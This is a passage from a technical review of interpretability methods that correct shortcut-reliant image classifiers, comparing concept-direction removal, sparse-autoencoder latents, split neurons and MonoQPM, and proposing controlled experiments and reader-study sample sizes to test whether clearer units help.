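Another way to limit the damage is to leave most inputs uncorrected. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) run the network once and apply P-ClArC only if the input meets a condition. The *class condition* is that the network predicts a class linked to the artefact, and the *artefact condition* is that a separate classifier detects the artefact. They also tested both conditions together. The class condition suits cases like the tench and the digital clock, where a shortcut for one class is valid evidence for another.

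In the X-ray example, applying the correction only to images with a marker (the artefact condition) reduces the harm it does but doesn't eliminate it. The uncorrected network misclassifies only the 10% of images that have a marker but no pneumonia. Removing the mixed direction u + 0.6v from every image makes the network classify them all as healthy, so it misclassifies the 50% with pneumonia. If the direction is removed only from images with a marker, the network again detects pneumonia in images without one. But it still misses pneumonia in the 40% of images that have both, so its error rate is 40%, compared with 10% before the correction.

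Bareeva and colleagues first tested the method on computer-generated images of birds from two classes. They added a green box to a third of the training images of class 0 and relabelled those images as class 1. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy on images without the box, then on images with it.

| When the correction applies | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
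| Never | 98.8 / 12.1 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 99.4 / 6.1 |
| Always | 40.1 / 100.0 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 91.6 / 3.0 |
| Network predicts class 1 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 99.4 / 6.1 |
| Detector finds the box | 97.6 / 97.0 | 95.2 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 3.0 |
| Both | 97.6 / 97.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 99.4 / 6.1 |

In ResNet18, ordinary images of class 1 also had high values along the box's direction. Removing that direction from every image made the network predict class 0 every time, judging by its accuracy and F1 scores. This is the same failure as in the X-ray example. VGG16 instead seems to have predicted class 1 every time.

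The artefact condition solved the problem for ResNet18, but no version improved the other two networks on images with the box. With both conditions, their clean accuracy recovered because the correction no longer had any effect, leaving their accuracies exactly the same as those of the uncorrected networks.

A heatmap measure would have missed this failure. It estimates what share of the evidence for a prediction comes from the artefact's area. For VGG16 with both conditions, that share fell from 22.7% to 11.3%, even though the box misled the network as often as before.

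In a version with ten classes, the researchers placed ten background objects in training images of class 0 and removed all ten directions. ResNet18's accuracy on clean images fell from 93.3% to 3.6% when the correction always applied, but stayed between 92.6% and 93.3% with any of the conditions. Accuracy on images with the objects was 100% before and after correction, but this is only weak evidence of whether the model relied on the objects, because they indicated the correct class.

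The researchers then tested skin-lesion classifiers on ISIC2019, correcting for band-aids, skin markers and light reflections. The first number in each cell is accuracy on clean images, and the second is accuracy after the researchers added a reflection to every test image.

| When the correction applies | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
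| Always | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
| Network predicts a linked class | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| Detector finds the artefact | 83.0 / 46.2 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| Both | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Applying the correction only under certain conditions prevented most of the damage to clean images. But on images with reflections, the artefact condition performed worse than the class condition in all three networks, probably because the detector missed some reflections. For VGG16, correcting every image worked best on images with reflections but lowered performance on clean images by 15.7 percentage points. The best choice depends on how often the artefact occurs in practice.

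The reflection CAV also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for a diagnosis. Correlation in the data doesn't easily explain this, because the researchers had fitted the CAV to pairs of images that differed only in an added reflection, so skin tone was the same in both sets. The layer probably represents bright reflections and pale areas in similar ways. If so, choosing better examples wouldn't separate them, and the layer would need separate units for the two.

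Applying the correction only when a condition is met changes which images it affects, but the direction still mixes concepts as much as before. The gain in clean accuracy is therefore not evidence of clearer units, though it shows that clearer units aren't always needed to reduce collateral damage.

### Comparing corrections on the same networks

Delzer and Bender compared five corrections by applying each to the same biased ResNet-18 networks. They used nine datasets, including faces with a watermark and tissue images whose colour depended on the hospital. Eight of the datasets had only 800 training images each, with eight images for the rarest combination of class and shortcut. The table averages the results over all nine datasets.

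| Correction | What it does | Average accuracy across groups (%) | Accuracy on the weakest group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on groups of equal size | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | Retrains the network with more weight on groups it gets wrong | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | Removes the CAV and retrains the later layers | 75.2 | 47.9 |
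| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty on the gradient along the CAV | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Adds altered images to the training data | 84.1 | 63.4 |

In Delzer and Bender's experiments, P-ClArC improved average group accuracy on every dataset, although it had ruined several of Bareeva and colleagues' networks. The extra training probably explains much of the difference. In the X-ray example, retraining after the removal restored the correct diagnoses by strengthening the remaining pneumonia signal. Delzer and Bender also tried different layers and types of CAV for each dataset, and fitted each CAV to images of one class.

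*Counterfactual knowledge distillation*, the best method on average, uses neither units nor directions. It changes an image until the classifier's answer changes, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If the classifier now predicts a smile but the person isn't smiling, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but here it was a network trained on unbiased data, which gave this method information that the others didn't have. It wasn't always the best method, and on one version of the tissue images, accuracy on the weakest group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

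The other four methods were given labels for the shortcut, but people often don't have such labels. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy, a method that groups images by which parts influenced the network's prediction. SpRAy gave no usable labels for four of the nine datasets. On one, it grouped faces by the colour of the background instead of by gender.

Wrong labels can make a correction harmful. On images of ovarian follicles, where size was the shortcut, RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with correct labels but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from SpRAy. P-ClArC still reached 78.3%. The difference may be partly chance, because the rarer groups had too few images to choose settings reliably. The eight smaller datasets had only two validation images in each rare group.

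### Switching off sparse latents

SHIFT, a method by Marks and colleagues, uses sparse latents instead of a fitted direction. A person examines the latents that influence a classifier, decides which ones should be irrelevant to the task, and switches those off. This doesn't require examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, but it requires latents that a person can interpret.

The usual test uses short biographies labelled with a profession and a gender. Suppose every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier trained to predict profession may learn to predict gender instead. To find out, researchers test it on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

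The *spurious correlation removal score* automates this test. A program chooses the latents that carry the unwanted concept and sets them to zero. The score is

(ablated accuracy − biased accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − biased accuracy),

where all three accuracies are for the balanced set. The biased accuracy is that of the original classifier, the ablated accuracy is that of the same classifier without the chosen latents, and the oracle accuracy is that of a classifier trained on balanced data. If these are 60%, 81% and 95%, the score is 21/35, or 0.6. A score of 1 means that the correction did as well as balanced training, and a negative score means that it made the classifier worse.

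Because it is a single number, the score can't separate the two kinds of failure. The table shows two corrections that both score 0.6.

| Classifier | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| Correction A | 95% | 67% | 81% |
| Correction B | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Correction A leaves some reliance on gender, while Correction B removes the difference between groups but also loses information about professions. Reporting accuracy for each group would show which of these outcomes a correction produced.

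Brzozowski and Chung used this score to test aligned training, their constraint on each latent's encoder and decoder directions. They compared SAEs with about 65,000 latents, with and without the constraint. On the language model Pythia-160M, the constraint improved the score at every level of sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary SAEs did slightly better when up to about 110 latents were active at a time. Constrained SAEs did better above that number, and the gap widened as more latents were active.

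They suggest that the constraint helps more when an SAE has to be more selective. But an SAE with more active latents is less selective, so the Gemma results suggest the opposite. Ordinary training may instead work poorly when many latents are active, leaving more for the constraint to improve.

The two kinds of SAE had the same task, dictionary size and range of sparsity, which makes this a better test of units than a comparison between latents and CAVs. However, aligned training also improved reconstruction and nearly eliminated dead latents. The scores may therefore be higher because the program had more working latents to choose from, not because the latents were clearer.

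### Removing the same latents in different ways

The effect of a correction also depends on how it removes the latents. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) tried to remove gender from CLIP's image activations using an SAE with 16,384 latents. They chose the 16 latents whose values differed most between photographs of men and women, then compared several ways of removing them.

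Switching off latents normally means subtracting what they add to the reconstruction, which depends on their decoder directions. The researchers instead projected out the encoder directions.

Removing all 16 encoder directions can erase more than gender. Suppose one latent responds to women and has the direction h + g, while another responds to men and has the direction h − g, where g is gender and h is something common to both, such as visible hair. Removing both directions also removes h, because their sum is 2h. Their difference, 2g, contains only gender. Bărbălau and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict gender from the 16 latents and used its weights to combine the encoder directions into one.

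They measured the remaining bias by searching for images and comparing the proportions of men and women in the top 500 results with those in the whole dataset. The measure, KL divergence, is 0 if the proportions match. If the dataset is half women, a value of about 0.08 means that roughly 70% of the results show one gender. To measure collateral damage, they tested how well CLIP could still detect hair colour in the group where it did worst. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

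| What the correction removes | Gender bias | Detection of hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| The 16 latents' part of the reconstruction | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| All 16 decoder directions | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| All 16 encoder directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| One combined decoder direction | 0.099 | 0.752 |
| One combined encoder direction | 0.079 | 0.752 |
| One CAV fitted to the original activations | 0.146 | 0.754 |

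All rows except the first and last used the same selected latents, so the clarity of the latents can't explain differences among these rows. Switching off the latents in the usual way nearly destroyed CLIP's ability to detect hair colour, while removing one combined direction left it almost intact. Someone who tried only the usual way might have blamed the latents for damage caused by the removal method.

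The rows also differ in how many directions were projected out. Projecting out 16 removed more bias than projecting out one, but also more information about hair. The fairest comparison of encoder and decoder directions is between the two combined directions, which each remove one dimension and preserve hair colour equally well. Of these two, the encoder direction leaves less bias.

The paper reports that the usual procedure leaves 3.2 times as much bias as its own method, but the comparison varies both how latents are chosen and how they are removed. In that comparison, the usual procedure used the latents with the largest weights in a gender classifier and left a bias of 0.260, worse than with no correction. With the same 16 latents as in the table, it left less bias than the combined encoder direction (0.061 against 0.079). On those latents, the new method's advantage is that it preserves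 hair colour.

No method of choosing latents was best in every case. On FairFace, another collection of photographs, choosing the latents with the largest classifier weights gave the better result. A third method chose latents whose values correlated with CLIP's score for how well an image matched words such as "male". This method made the bias worse in several cases.

The comparison with the CAV is more directly relevant to clarity. Both methods used the same kind of gender labels and removed one direction from the same activations. Removing the combined latents' direction reduced gender bias, while removing the CAV increased it, and both preserved hair colour. Bărbălau and colleagues argue that restricting the direction to 16 gender-related latents excludes other features that correlate with gender.

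But a restriction to any 16 directions might have helped, even if the latents were no clearer than neurons. The researchers could have tested this by using the same rule to choose 16 neurons, or 16 latents from an SAE with random weights, and combining them in the same way.

### Steering with split neurons

Bağcı and colleagues used DUNE's subunits to steer LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words. To remove mentions of cars from its captions, a user can switch off the subunits that respond to cars and leave the rest of each neuron active. A good edit should preserve correct statements about everything else in the picture.

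The earlier neuron for cats and cars shows what switching off a subunit can achieve.

| What someone switches off | Bright cat | Bright car | Bright picture with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| The whole neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The car subunit | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of every weight and the bias | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Switching off the car subunit removes five-sixths of the neuron's response to the car and keeps five-sixths of its response to the cat. The edit is imperfect because the subunit also carries half of the brightness signal, but switching off the whole neuron would remove all of its response to the cat.

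Comparing DUNE only with switching off whole neurons would favour DUNE, because switching off part of a neuron changes the network less and so should usually preserve more, even if the part is no clearer than the whole. Halving every weight also preserves some of the response to cats, but it reduces the responses to cats and cars equally.

Bağcı and colleagues divided weights at random when they tested whether DUNE's subunits were clearer. Those random subunits could also serve as a control for steering, if researchers switched off the same number of them and chose them by the same procedure. If switching off DUNE's subunits then removed more mentions of cars with the same loss of other correct statements, the advantage would have to come from how DUNE divides the weights.

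## Experimental designs that isolate the effect of clearer units

An experiment on clearer units should change only the units. *MonoQPM*, from November 2026, comes close. It freezes an image classifier, splits its final units into narrower concepts, and measures whether the classifier becomes more useful. This is a good starting point, but a full test needs more because the experiment includes no human readers.

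### Splitting the units of a frozen classifier

The classifier is a Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM), a design that Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues introduced in *QPM* (2025). In its last step, it scores each class by summing that class's five units, which is simple enough to check by hand. The network has only 50 final units for 200 bird species, so each unit counts towards the scores of 20 species on average.

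To build a QPM, the researchers first train an ordinary network with a penalty that pushes its units to respond to different parts of an image. An optimisation program then picks 50 of the 2,048 units and assigns five to each class. It selects for units that correlate with the class and differ from one another, and no two classes get the same five. The researchers then retrain the network with these assignments fixed. On the bird photographs, the QPM is 85.1% accurate, compared with 86.6% for an ordinary network.

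*MonoQPM* argues that this sparse last step rules out superposition in the final units, although the earlier paper said only that it "likely prohibits" superposition. The units can still be polysemantic. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, each unit serves about 100 of them, and few concepts matter equally to 100 kinds of object. If a unit responds to both gulls and sports cars, a picture of a gull also raises the score of every sports car class that uses the unit. *MonoQPM* tries to remove this interference.

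The method splits one unit at a time, using training images that the network classifies correctly. For each image, it lists the share of positions at which each channel in the earlier layers is positive after the ReLU. Images that activate the unit for different reasons should produce different lists. PCA shortens the lists, and linear discriminant analysis then reduces each one to a single number, chosen to separate the classes as much as possible relative to the variation within them. The method fits different numbers of bell curves to these values, keeps the number that best balances fit against complexity, and treats each curve as a concept.

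A class belongs to a concept if its images fall under that concept's curve with an average probability of at least half what an even split would give, which is 25% when there are two curves. One bird unit split into a concept for white seabirds and another for sparrows. The parakeet auklet belonged to both, with average probabilities of 66% and 34%.

For a new image, MonoQPM finds which of a unit's classes has the highest score in the original network. The unit's concepts that include this class keep its activation, while its other concepts take the value the unit has when it detects nothing. The network's top prediction never changes, but wrong classes can lose support.

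### Smaller prediction sets

*MonoQPM* measures the benefit of clearer units with *conformal prediction*, which gives a set of possible classes instead of a single answer. A separate batch of labelled images determines how large the sets must be to contain the correct class with a chosen probability, called the coverage. This coverage is guaranteed on average for new images of the same kind. Any classifier can reach 88% coverage by listing enough classes, so a better classifier is one that reaches it with fewer.

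Suppose a classifier gives a gull 70%, a tern 14%, and about 2% to each of eight cars that share a unit with the gull. *Adaptive prediction sets* (APS) adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, it includes the gull, the tern and six cars. If splitting the unit reduces the cars' probabilities to almost zero, the gull and the tern rise to about 83% and 17%, and two classes are enough. A simpler rule, THR, includes every class whose probability is above a threshold, so small errors spread over many classes affect it much less.

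On ImageNet, MonoQPM reached 88% coverage with APS sets 66% as large as the frozen QPM's. The table shows the number of wrong classes in the set, averaged over all levels of coverage. The clustering baseline groups classes that had similar weights in the ordinary network and splits units until each unit has two concepts on average.

| Classifier (ResNet-50) | Birds, APS | Birds, THR | ImageNet, APS | ImageNet, THR |
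|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.05 | 0.65 | 5.49 | 2.15 |
| QPM | 2.75 | 1.18 | 20.46 | 9.73 |
| Clustering baseline | 2.00 | 1.13 | 17.03 | 10.20 |
| MonoQPM | 1.97 | 1.03 | 16.45 | 9.33 |

By this measure, the improvement on ImageNet is 20% for APS and 4% for THR, so the headline figure comes from a favourable rule and coverage level. Under APS, MonoQPM also recovers only about a quarter of the loss caused by converting to a QPM. The simple baseline achieves most of the APS gain, though it makes THR worse.

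Set sizes can change even when the units stay the same. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) shows that dividing all class scores by a number above 1, which makes the probabilities more even, tends to enlarge APS sets. *MonoQPM* therefore compares its splits with such rescaling on the bird data. Rescaling improved one rule but worsened the other, while splitting the units improved both.

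Splitting doesn't help automatically. Grouping the bird images by DINOv3's summary of the whole picture instead of by ReLU patterns raised the averages to 3.39 for APS and 2.26 for THR, worse than with no split. This makes it more likely that the successful splits removed real interference. A stricter control would divide each unit's classes at random into groups of the same sizes, because MonoQPM lowers the scores of classes outside the leading class's group, and even a random grouping would do some of that.

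### Birds, cars and readers

The researchers combined 200 bird species and 196 car models into one dataset, CUBCars, to test the splits against a known answer. Birds and cars share almost no concepts except colour, and the cars in each class come in many colours. A unit used for both birds and cars therefore almost certainly has at least two meanings.

The researchers scored each concept by the share of its pairs of classes that came from the same original dataset. The average was 0.62 for the QPM's units, 0.93 for the clustering baseline and 1.00 for MonoQPM, which also scored 1.00 on two other networks. MonoQPM had no information about which classes were birds, but it used the class labels, and the difference between birds and cars is probably the easiest to find. On birds alone, the classes within a MonoQPM concept had an average similarity of 0.70 according to human annotations, the same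 as for the clustering baseline.

Perfect separation also brought almost no additional benefit. On CUBCars, the average number of wrong classes under APS was 2.69 for MonoQPM and 2.71 for the baseline. Under THR, it was 1.18 for MonoQPM and 1.15 for the baseline. Because a measure of clarity can improve without changing the practical outcome, an experiment has to measure the two separately.

It is also unclear whether readers would understand the new concepts. *MonoQPM* deliberately avoids comparing them with human vocabulary. If a network treats black and brown as unrelated, splitting a unit between them may improve its predictions, even though a person would see only "dark" in both groups. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the more general point that a structurally well-defined unit can encode distinctions that don't match human categories.

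Smaller prediction sets may help people choose the right answer. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave some participants the model's top three classes and others conformal sets with about the same coverage, which averaged 1.7 to 2.5 classes. Those with conformal sets were more accurate at recognising objects, emotions and types of name. But a short list can help someone with the task without teaching them anything about how the classifier made it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the set doesn't indicate which of its members are more credible.

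### One network, several kinds of unit

A fuller experiment could use a frozen image network with a skin lesion classifier on top. Bağcı and colleagues have done part of this by comparing many kinds of unit on one frozen DINOv2, with separate scores for clarity and faithfulness. In their steering test, DUNE preserved more of the other concepts in a caption than the original neurons or four SAEs did, at several rates of removing the target concept. But the units in that test differed in more than clarity. Each comparison in the table rules out a different mistake.

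| Units | False conclusion that the comparison prevents |
|---|---|
| Original neurons | An explanation works because of its new units, when the neurons would have done as well |
| Randomly rotated neurons | Neurons work because training lined them up with concepts, when any axes would do |
| PCA directions | A few units work because they are clear, when they simply carry most of the variation |
| Frozen random dictionary | An SAE has learned a concept, when one of its many latents fits by chance |
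| Trained SAE | Sparse dictionaries don't help, when only the random one was poor |
| Split neurons | Clear units always cost accuracy, when an exact split might avoid the loss |

Even so, none of these comparisons changes clarity alone. A more direct test would take a trained SAE and spoil its clarity on purpose. Suppose latent f₁ responds to coloured patches and latent f₂ to bluish pigment in a lesion. The experimenters could replace them with

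g₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and g₂ = (f₂ − f₁)/√2,

and combine the two decoder directions in the same way. The decoder would then rebuild exactly the same activations from the same number of units, but g₁ would respond to both concepts. A ridge probe would work equally well on either version. Switching off f₁ removes the patch signal and leaves the pigment alone, whereas switching off g₁ removes only half of each signal and makes each concept lower the reading for the other.

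If readers, sparse probes and corrections did just as well with the mixed latents, the SAE's clarity could hardly explain its advantage over neurons. If they did worse, the cause could be either the loss of clarity or the loss of sparsity, because after mixing a patch alone activates both units.

The clarity scores should come from labelled images that were not used to choose the units, and cover both halves of clarity. They should also be measured on the units that readers see or that a correction removes, since the average over a whole dictionary may be quite different.

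### An outcome for each family

For concept discovery, the outcome is how accurately readers predict the classifier's output on new images. One control group should get no explanation, and another should get only example images. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) shows why the second group matters. Its participants chose which of four classes a scene classifier had predicted, and they were right 63% to 65% of the time with explanations based on labelled concepts, compared with 60% with ten example images per class. People had named those concepts, so clear names alone don't guarantee a large benefit.

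For probing, the outcome is selectivity on pairs of images that differ in one attribute. If a patch probe changes its answer in 70% of pairs that differ only in a patch and in 20% of pairs that differ only in a ruler, its selectivity is 50 percentage points. Accuracy wouldn't reveal that the probe responds to rulers if patches and rulers usually appeared together. The experiment needs both a sparse probe, which can benefit from clear units, and a ridge probe. The ridge probe should give identical results for the neurons and their random rotation, so any difference indicates an error in the set-up.

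For model correction, the outcome is accuracy on the worst group at a fixed loss of clean accuracy. The experimenters could strengthen each correction until accuracy on clean validation images falls by one percentage point, then test it on groups such as cancers beside patches. Without a fixed loss, a correction can look safe when it does almost nothing, or effective when it damages the whole classifier.

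### What else has to match

A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a unit that matches a concept by chance. A layer with 768 neurons has 768 candidates for a concept, while an SAE eight times as large has 6,144. The frozen random dictionary should therefore be as large as the SAE. A further test could select 768 SAE latents at random before searching for matches.

A comparison between kinds of units should show or edit the same number of each. In *Overlooked factors*, people recognised 71.7% of the concepts present in an image when they had 8 to check, 61.0% with 16 and 56.8% with 32. An explanation that used 32 neurons could therefore seem harder to understand than one that used 8 latents merely because it had more units. In a correction, removing more directions can eliminate more of the shortcut but also cause more damage.

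If a strong language model names the latents and a fixed word list names the neurons, readers may prefer the latents because of their names. Researchers should therefore name all the units with the same procedure and test the names on new inputs. Zhang and Wang define a description's *lift* as the score of predictions based on it minus the score of predictions that ignore it. For a unit that is active on 1% of images, always predicting "inactive" is 99% accurate, so a description whose predictions are 99.4% accurate has a lift of only 0.4 points. As a control, another group of readers could see the same names attached to the wrong units. If they did as well as readers who saw the names on the right units, the names would be helping readers guess the task without explaining the classifier.

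An SAE can do badly because its latents are unclear or because its reconstruction x̂ has lost information. To separate these causes, the experimenters could also test neurons read from x̂ instead of the original activations x. These neurons have lost the same information but are still polysemantic. When correcting the classifier, they could save the error e = x − x̂ and add it back after editing a latent, so that without an edit the classifier behaves exactly as before. The error may contain part of the shortcut, so it is worth reporting results both with and without it.

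*Information from the preceding layer.* Split neurons have access to information from the preceding layer that the other units don't. In the layer that Bağcı and colleagues studied, DUNE uses 3,072 activations from the preceding layer, while an SAE uses only the layer's own 768. In the earlier example, a probe on the subunits could tell a cat from a car, although the original neuron's activation was the same for both. If a probe on the preceding layer could do the same, it would be wrong to credit the subunits' clarity.

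Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) provide a suitable comparison in *Conditional probing*. They train one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the representation of interest, then subtract the first score from the second. This avoids penalising the representation for lacking information that the baseline already provides. In the language model RoBERTa, they found that part-of-speech information beyond what the word itself reveals lasts into deeper layers than subtracting the baseline's score from the representation's own score had suggested.

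Comparing linear probes on DUNE subunits with a baseline of linear probes on the preceding layer would show what splitting the neurons makes easier to use. Each subunit is a weighted sum of the preceding layer's activations plus a constant, so any linear probe on the subunits is equivalent to some linear probe on that layer. With unlimited data and no regularization penalty, probes on the subunits therefore can't outperform the baseline. If they did better when the probe had few training examples or could use only a few units, that would be evidence that the split itself helps, especially if a random split of the same neurons didn't help as much.

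### How many readers

Reader studies need to be large. Suppose people predict the classifier's output correctly 70% of the time with one kind of unit and 75% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

independent answers. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

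Answers from one person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person gives m answers and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

In *Overlooked factors*, each participant judged ten images, and the standard deviations of their accuracy were between 22 and 30 percentage points. If these describe the spread between people's scores, the variance was roughly two to four times as large as for independent answers, which would have given a standard deviation of about 15 points. With a factor of 2.5, each group needs about 3,125 answers, or 313 people with ten answers each. Asking everyone for 40 answers would reduce this only to about 235 people, because additional answers from the same person add little new information.

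By this standard, *Overlooked factors*, with 125 participants in four groups, was too small to settle whether concepts help. The observed difference between 8-concept and example-based explanations was 4.8 points, with an uncertainty of about ±14 points if the groups were equal in size. Cresswell and colleagues treated each person's overall accuracy as a single observation, which avoids counting answers from the same person as independent, but they had only 50 people per group.

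Comparing several kinds of unit further increases the number of answers needed. If the experimenters test five alternatives against the original neurons and use a 1% significance level for each to limit false positives, they need about 1,860 answers per group instead of 1,250, before allowing for clustering. They would need fewer answers if they named one main comparison in advance, such as clear latents against the same latents after mixing, and recruited enough people for that.
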